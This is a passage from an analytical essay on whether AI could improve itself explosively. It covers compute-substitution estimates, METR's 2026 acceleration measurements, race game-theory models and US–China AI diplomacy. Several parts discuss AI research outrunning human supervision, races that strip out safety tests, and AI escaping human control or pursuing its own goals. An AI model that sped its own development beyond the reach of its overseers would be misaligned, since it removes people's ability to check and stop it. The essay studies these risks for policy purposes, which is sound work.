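The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then already set off an explosion. When σ is exactly 1 and compute and labour matter equally, r has to exceed 2, which is above any of the central estimates Ho and Whitfill obtained by counting papers.

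To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies behave in this way when compute can replace labour. The second version of the model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Those experiments became dearer faster than wages rose, because the models kept growing, and the companies still spent a larger share on them. That is how companies behave when they cannot do without something. The two versions give opposite answers:

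| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, so Whitfill and Wu treat the main estimate of −0.10 as zero, which means that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. They describe the results of these checks as similar, but in the last row the estimate for the first version also falls below 1. The data on research compute are also very thin. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development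 compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The best reply to the compute objection is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this but treats the benefit as fixed, whereas AI researchers might become better at predicting large results from small tests. There is some evidence against this reply. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software progress had been faster at the largest scale (about 2.5 times a year) than at small scale (about 1.5 times). If the best new methods only help on bigger machines, software progress will stall when the machines stop growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large machines because they expected larger machines every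 year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for other methods.

### Work that resists automation

AI might automate most research work but leave the slowest part to people. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the whole can go at most ten times faster. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

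Measures of output can hide such a bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code as in 2024, and METR (2026) shows in a July note that this increase is compatible with two very different situations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, while the rest of the research process limited the value of the extra code. Or AI may have made coding only moderately faster, and the extra code was valuable. In the first case, further gains in coding would do little for research.

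AI also has trouble with judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics but poorly when success is slow or hard to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

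However, the share of work that only people can do is not fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all depend on one another, and lets the human-only share shrink as the technology improves. In such a model, running more copies of the same AI soon stops helping, but a more capable AI removes part of the bottleneck. Some of this is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Even if people always had to do a tenth of the work, research could speed up tenfold.

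AI is also better at improving some parts of a system than others, which could produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose two components of a training process use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them endlessly more efficient. Total compute can fall by no more than half, because the other component still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, and people watching the improving component could mistake one for the start of an explosion.

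### Training runs, data and adoption

A large training run takes months, which rules out a takeoff of a hundred hours but does much less to rule out one of several months. A developer could shorten the run, but the resulting model would be less capable. On the ECI estimate, a model trained for nine days instead of three months on the same chips, and so with a tenth of the compute, would score about 15 points lower. That is almost the whole difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8. If software efficiency tripled each year, it could make up the difference in about two years. At eight times that pace, it would take about three months.

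Data may be a harder limit. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text and better practice problems. AI can write programming problems and check the answers by itself, but it cannot get experimental results from the physical world that way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's example that no amount of intelligence can quickly find out what a drug does over decades of use.

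This limit affects some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Takeoff could then be hard in software and mathematics but gradual in medicine or manufacturing. But skill in one field might carry over to others, for instance if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

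Adoption has been slow. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. So far, weaker versions of AI have not brought the economic transformation that Christiano expected. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

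However, AI can be used to improve AI without the rest of the economy adopting it. A company can use its best model in its own research the day training ends. Slow adoption could slow this loop mainly by limiting the revenue that pays for chips, but investors currently cover much of that cost, and a government could too. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that AI will affect the economy gradually, but weak evidence that AI itself will progress gradually.

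### Measurements from late 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

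The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

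METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If correct, this is the most important evidence so far against a gradual transition.

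Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress also comes from growing training compute, so software must improve two to three times as fast as before. Software progress in turn depends on labour as well as compute for experiments. If the two count equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of the software figure. She settles on roughly tenfold today, because the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold. The calculation assumes that σ is 1, the middle case between Whitfill and Wu's two results.

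METR's other main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. METR previously estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the next update, was published on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

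A constant doubling time, however short, means steady exponential growth. An explosion would require the doubling time to keep falling. It has fallen once, possibly for reasons other than AI doing research. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, which has to stop once it takes up a large part of their budgets. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which the November figures do not yet show. The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

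Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures, alongside the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. If people had done the other 74% at their old pace, total output would have risen by only about a third. For METR's estimate to be right, AI must also have sped up the work that people still lead.

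### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining one

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

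A doubled pace is still different from self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. World AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and staff at the leading companies two- to threefold. No company has tested whether its progress would keep accelerating if it stopped buying chips.

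Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate how strong the loop would have to be. About 15% more effective compute raises a model's ECI score by one point. If software improves in proportion to research effort, and that point makes research at least 15% more productive, the gain is enough to produce the next point and progress accelerates. If it adds less, each round is weaker than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even if the whole fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is real, it comes to only 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

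The gap between 9% and 15% is not a safe margin. The threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that it rises tenfold. If only that figure changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. However, the fourfold gain is probably too high, and it covers only human labour, which is one part of research. The newer twelvefold estimate has the same problem. Spread over the same 16 points, it would come to 17% per point, but only 8% if labour makes up half of research effort, and even less if the newest internal models score higher than Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

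Cotra thinks AI's acceleration of research could compound quickly, and that simply extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also accounts for faster research using up the easy discoveries sooner, which slows the process. AI therefore has to help more each month just to keep research going at the doubled pace.

Below the threshold, progress can still be very fast as long as someone keeps adding chips and researchers. Its speed then depends on how much companies and governments are willing to spend, and fear of a rival can change their spending much more easily than it can change the returns to research.

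## Why rival states might race, and whether the United States and China are racing

Vinge never explained why a government would want superintelligence badly enough to race for it. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong offered a reason in the outline of a paper comparing a race for AI with the race for the atomic bomb. They started from the philosopher David Chalmers's observation that people who could produce an intelligence explosion might still choose to slow it down or avoid it. A state might do neither if it believed that the winner would gain overwhelming military power.

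### How months could become years

Shulman and Armstrong thought the prize in an AI race would be an intelligence explosion, because it would speed up the development of every new capability. Automated weapons such as drones do little to upset the balance between leading militaries, since a state with slightly older technology can still defend itself or deter an attack, if necessary with nuclear weapons. But a state that got advanced AI a few months before anyone else might use it to set off an intelligence explosion. Its rivals would then be many technological generations behind, despite being only months behind in time, until they had explosions of their own. One generation of weapons rarely gives a decisive advantage over the one before it, but several generations together might, and Shulman and Armstrong thought such a gap could let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear-armed rival.

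Suppose an intelligence explosion makes research ten times faster than today, and one state reaches it three months before another. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as would take 30 months at today's pace. If the rival then speeds up by the same factor, the gap stays the same, but if the leader is still accelerating, the gap grows.

Thirty months of progress may cover several generations of AI models, but weapons take longer to develop. If a new generation of weapons takes ten years at today's pace, the leader in this example gains a quarter of a generation. It would need research a hundred times faster than today's to gain two and a half generations. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead amounts to only six months of progress.

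A longer lead would also be enough, and nuclear weapons provide a precedent. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project and Britain had taken part in it. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a four-year lead would amount to 40 years of progress at today's pace. But several AI companies now have models of similar strength, so a lead that long looks unlikely unless one country's developers fall far behind.

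The argument therefore depends on states expecting a hard takeoff, or something close to one. If governments expected a gradual takeoff, a lead of a few months would be worth much less to them, and they would have much less reason to take risks to get it. This differs from Vinge's scenario, in which the race itself makes the transition fast.

Shulman and Armstrong described one way a race could also speed up AI research. More computing power lets AI systems think faster or run in more copies, which accelerates research but leaves people unable to supervise the work in detail. Because an accident would threaten everyone while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, each state would have a reason to accept more risk than the states would choose together. The states least worried about the risk would be the most likely to lead.

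An arms-control treaty could in principle prevent this. Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. Bombs require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research requires only skilled people and computers. A state that cheated on a nuclear treaty would face sanctions afterwards, but one that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore them.

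### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, revived the argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Other analysts have suggested that a state could use it, for example, to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defence.

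The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would work. He argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A submarine fleet can deter an attack even if it can be detected, because the attacker has to be confident of destroying nearly all of it at once and cannot rehearse the attack.

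Rendall and colleagues also cite Fearon and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for the point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. This weakens the arithmetic above. Suppose a new missile defence takes two years to build once the design is ready. If the leader finishes the design three months before its rival, it also finishes building three months earlier, so it has the system to itself for three months, however many years of ordinary research went into the design. Cyberattacks are an important exception because software needs no factory. The advantage would also last longer if AI sped up the leader's factories as well.

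The CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes a similar objection on economic grounds. It argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, task by task and more cheaply than by other means, and that it would sometimes fail.

A rival might also copy the leader. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a three-month lag would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. Espionage that cut the lag to two weeks would reduce that gap to about five months. Aschenbrenner thought China could compete unless American laboratories greatly improved their security, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. However, a stolen model needs chips to run on. A state with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies, so it could have the same AI and still fall behind in research.

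These objections make a decisive advantage doubtful but don't rule it out. Rendall and colleagues say that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't make dominance more likely than failure. States could still race for an advantage that doesn't exist if their leaders believe in it.

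### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how such a belief could affect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to come first.

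The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 that know nothing about either team's capability, including their own. If they choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. Suppose that both have chosen 0.8 and one of them cuts its level by 0.01:

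- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008.
- In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, disaster is now 0.01 more likely. This costs it 0.005.

The team gains more than it loses by making the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one. The gain from further cuts shrinks as safety falls, and at a safety level of 0.5 it equals the loss. Neither team can then do better by changing its level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. At that level, half of all races end in disaster. If both teams had kept to full safety, each would still have won half the time, with no disasters.

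The risk of disaster rises when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice is to set its safety level at half its capability. A weak team then takes few precautions, because it has little chance of winning safely. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the risk of disaster is two thirds.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the size of the lead. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must set its safety level below the leader's by at least the difference in capability. With e = 1, it is willing to keep cutting until it has no safety left. The leader can therefore be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The average lead is one third, so the risk is again two thirds. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions.

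The table shows the risk of disaster that the formulas in the paper give for these and other values.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because each team is less likely to win at a given safety level and so has less to lose by cutting safety. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and differences in capability matter a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

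In reality, it isn't obvious how many teams to count. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but most of them have no chance of beating the leading American and Chinese companies.

Enmity could also exceed 1, meaning that one side would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory. Armstrong and colleagues left this case aside, but the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" expresses that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who reasoned this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

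The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should have a healthy lead so that it can give up part of it for safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead allows more safety. But safety is complete only if the lead is at least as large as enmity, and the leader also has to want to use its lead this way.

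How much states neglect safety depends largely on μ, which measures how much ability matters compared with neglecting safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race too little to decide it, with an effect "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, μ is large and states have little reason to neglect safety. This is plausible for the testing and research that companies do now, but stopping development for several months in the middle of a takeoff would set a state back much more.

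The model shows how a race could remove precautions, including pauses, but it doesn't represent time, so it can't be used to estimate whether the takeoff would last a month or a decade. Removing precautions would speed up the takeoff only if they take time, as a two-week review of each new generation of AI would. A state that dropped such a review would also lose the point at which people could stop the takeoff.

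### When restraint is rational

In some other models, states do better if they both hold back. Suppose two states each choose to race or pause. A mutual pause is worth 3 to each, a mutual race is worth 1, and pausing while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

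Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the state that races may lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Each state then prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2024 that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this sort and that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

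The difference comes entirely from the value of racing alone, which fell from 4 to 2. Even then, a state has reason to pause only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same. In this example, if p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + p, so pausing is better only if p is more than one half. A government that is sure its rival is racing should race too, and both may do so although neither wants to.

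*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, reaches both results by changing one assumption at a time. Its model begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other for cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI that pursues goals of its own.

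Roussel and colleagues quantify that shared danger in a model where, again, two states choose to race or pause. Each state's choice depends on four things: the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The model has four possible outcomes.

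| Outcome | What the frontrunner does | What the laggard does | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear catastrophe so much that racing offers nothing |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the frontrunner does | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will race |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The frontrunner expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
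| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear the other's victory more than catastrophe |

Preemption dominates when the two states are almost level, which fits the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that equal teams take no precautions. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about the technology also helps, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

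The model assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, while median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%. The surveys don't yield a single number, so 15% is a judgment about how to interpret them.

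A simplified calculation shows how the incentive to race depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. It assumes that the two states are level, that the winner takes everything, and that a state that races always beats one that pauses. If a safe win is worth 1 and both states pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do. Pausing is then the better choice if catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. With a 5% risk, catastrophe would have to be more than nine times as bad. People thinking about human extinction may find even that ratio low, but officials thinking about a serious accident may not.

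In the same calculation, a state whose rival is racing always does best by racing too. The rival's AI would be just as dangerous if the rival won, so a state that pauses alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. A mutual pause is therefore possible if a catastrophe would be bad enough, but the states still have to trust each other.

The disagreement with *Racing to the Precipice* is smaller than it looks, because both models depend on how losing compares with catastrophe. On the earlier model's scale, enmity equals W divided by the sum of one and the harm from catastrophe, so fear of a shared disaster has the same effect as lower enmity between the teams. With W at 1 and the harm at 2.3, enmity is about 0.3, a value at which the earlier model also predicts much less risk.

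Roussel and colleagues think fear of an AI catastrophe is growing, citing open letters, including one from 2023 with more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But the model's players are governments, and public concern is weak evidence of how a president or a politburo weighs catastrophe against defeat.

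Inspections could make a trust dilemma easier to escape by showing each side that the other has paused. But inspectors in a data centre would probably also learn how capable the other side is, and in *Racing to the Precipice* the risk rises when both sides know each other's capabilities. If inspections revealed that the two countries were nearly level, cheating could become more tempting, though also easier to detect.

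### Washington's race

The outcome of a trust dilemma depends on whether each side expects the other to cooperate, and Americans debating AI often assume that China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The conclusion follows only if the claim about China is true, and Thompson found that many who defended that claim admitted they were not experts on China.

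American politicians of both parties describe the rivalry as a race. After the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong language model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has promised to dismantle regulatory barriers to winning. In 2024, a congressional commission had already proposed a government crash programme to build AGI.

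Chip policy has been much less consistent. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would approve licences to sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip made by Nvidia. Jake Sullivan, the previous president's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it on the grounds that AI progress had reached a plateau and that strict controls would cost American companies the world's largest chip market. METR's measurements show that progress has since sped up, so the main premise of that defence no longer holds. If the government had been sure that the winner would dominate the world, it would hardly have let its rival buy the chips. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently.

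On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules again by restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

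Export controls are weak evidence of an arms race in the strict sense, because they slow a rival without speeding up the leader. They could raise or lower risk. Judging by the models, the United States could be more cautious if the controls keep China well behind. But China may treat them as a hostile act, which would increase enmity, and they give it a strong reason to build a chip industry that American rules can't restrict.

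### China's aims

Chinese companies want to build AI that improves itself. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

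These are commercial plans, and American companies have similar ones. An arms race requires states that fear each other's military power. CNAS examined whether China is pursuing AGI and found mixed, changing evidence. AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Shulman and Armstrong's argument, however, gives states a reason to race only if they expect AI to go far beyond human level.

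China may be competing mainly to put useful AI to work across its economy, which Beijing's policy emphasises. A country can do well at that with models slightly behind the best. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of government policy and partly because of constraints on the industry. Those constraints make the evidence harder to interpret, because a company without enough chips for the largest training runs will concentrate on cheap, practical models whatever its ambitions, and it might change course if it got the chips.

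Rendall and colleagues point out that the rivalry lacks the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the US government fears China more than it fears AI. The argument's weakness is that a secret Chinese programme would leave little public evidence, although it would need a great many advanced chips, which China is short of.

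Beijing has not offered to slow down either. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that China's minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, but that China rejected American calls for slower development. That same month, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. A state can refuse to slow down without racing, but a suspicious rival would have trouble telling the difference.

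The strongest Chinese warning came in mid-November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, it suggests that part of the Chinese leadership has begun to give great weight to the harm from a catastrophe. However, the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

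### The November 2026 summit

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had discussed AI twice earlier in the year. In Beijing in May, they told officials to set up a channel for talks. In Washington in September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

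Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after the new chip restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds few details.

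The most specific result was an agreement between the two presidents, as described by Bessent, that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This could make an accidental war less likely, but it covers the use of AI in weapons, which Shulman and Armstrong had set aside as the less important danger. Neither country promised to limit research, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, so the agreement does not slow the process that could produce a hard takeoff.

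Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. He added that competition would not affect the agreement. Both governments thus appear willing to cooperate on how armed forces use AI while competing to have the best AI.

The evidence shows that the United States and China are intense technological rivals, and that the American government often describes the rivalry as a race and sometimes acts accordingly. But it does not show that both states are rushing towards superintelligence because each fears the other will get there first. The evidence is weakest for China. China could start racing even without a technical breakthrough, because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, it may feel compelled to do so if it concludes that the United States is already racing.

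## How a race between states could speed up AI research

A government that wanted to win a race could merge several companies' computing power, switch chips from serving customers to research, waive safety tests or obtain a rival's methods. Each measure changes a particular quantity in the growth model, so one can estimate how much it would speed up research and at what point it would stop helping.

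### What a racing state can change

Chan and colleagues write research labour under full automation as kA. Ord breaks the constant k down, so that AI labour equals the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by software quality, A. The growth rate of software is then

(1/A) × dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

where δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is, and λ and β are still the returns to labour and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The generation time is missing from the equation, but it limits how often improvements can feed back into research.

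| What a state does | What changes in the model | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pools several companies' chips | C rises for the largest project | The country's stock of chips |
| Moves chips from serving customers to research | C rises, and research labour with it | The share of chips that served customers |
| Skips tests and approvals | Generation time falls | The time it takes to train a model or run an experiment |
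| Steals methods, or makes companies share them | A rises at once | The quality of the best existing software |

Pooling companies' compute speeds up research less than the number of chips suggests if the companies were already learning from each other. Suppose four equal companies merge. The new project has four times the compute of any one of them, but if each had quickly copied the others' discoveries, the four were already working much like a single project. The merger then helps mainly by ending duplicate experiments.

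The pressure to skip tests grows as AI research gets faster, because testing takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose that a takeoff needs ten generations of AI, and that each takes three months to develop and one month to test and approve. The takeoff lasts 40 months with the tests and 30 without them. If AI cuts development to two weeks per generation and testing still takes a month, the takeoff lasts 15 months with the tests and 5 without them. Testing therefore makes the slower takeoff a third longer and the faster one three times as long.

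A test slows the feedback loop in AI research only if the developer has to pass it before using a new model in its own research, so a test required only before public release would not slow it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal use and limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagined a six-month pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure the systems were safe, but he thought a country with a two-month lead would not dare to take one. He also warned that China could get through the explosion faster than the United States by dropping both sensible precautions and pointless bureaucracy.

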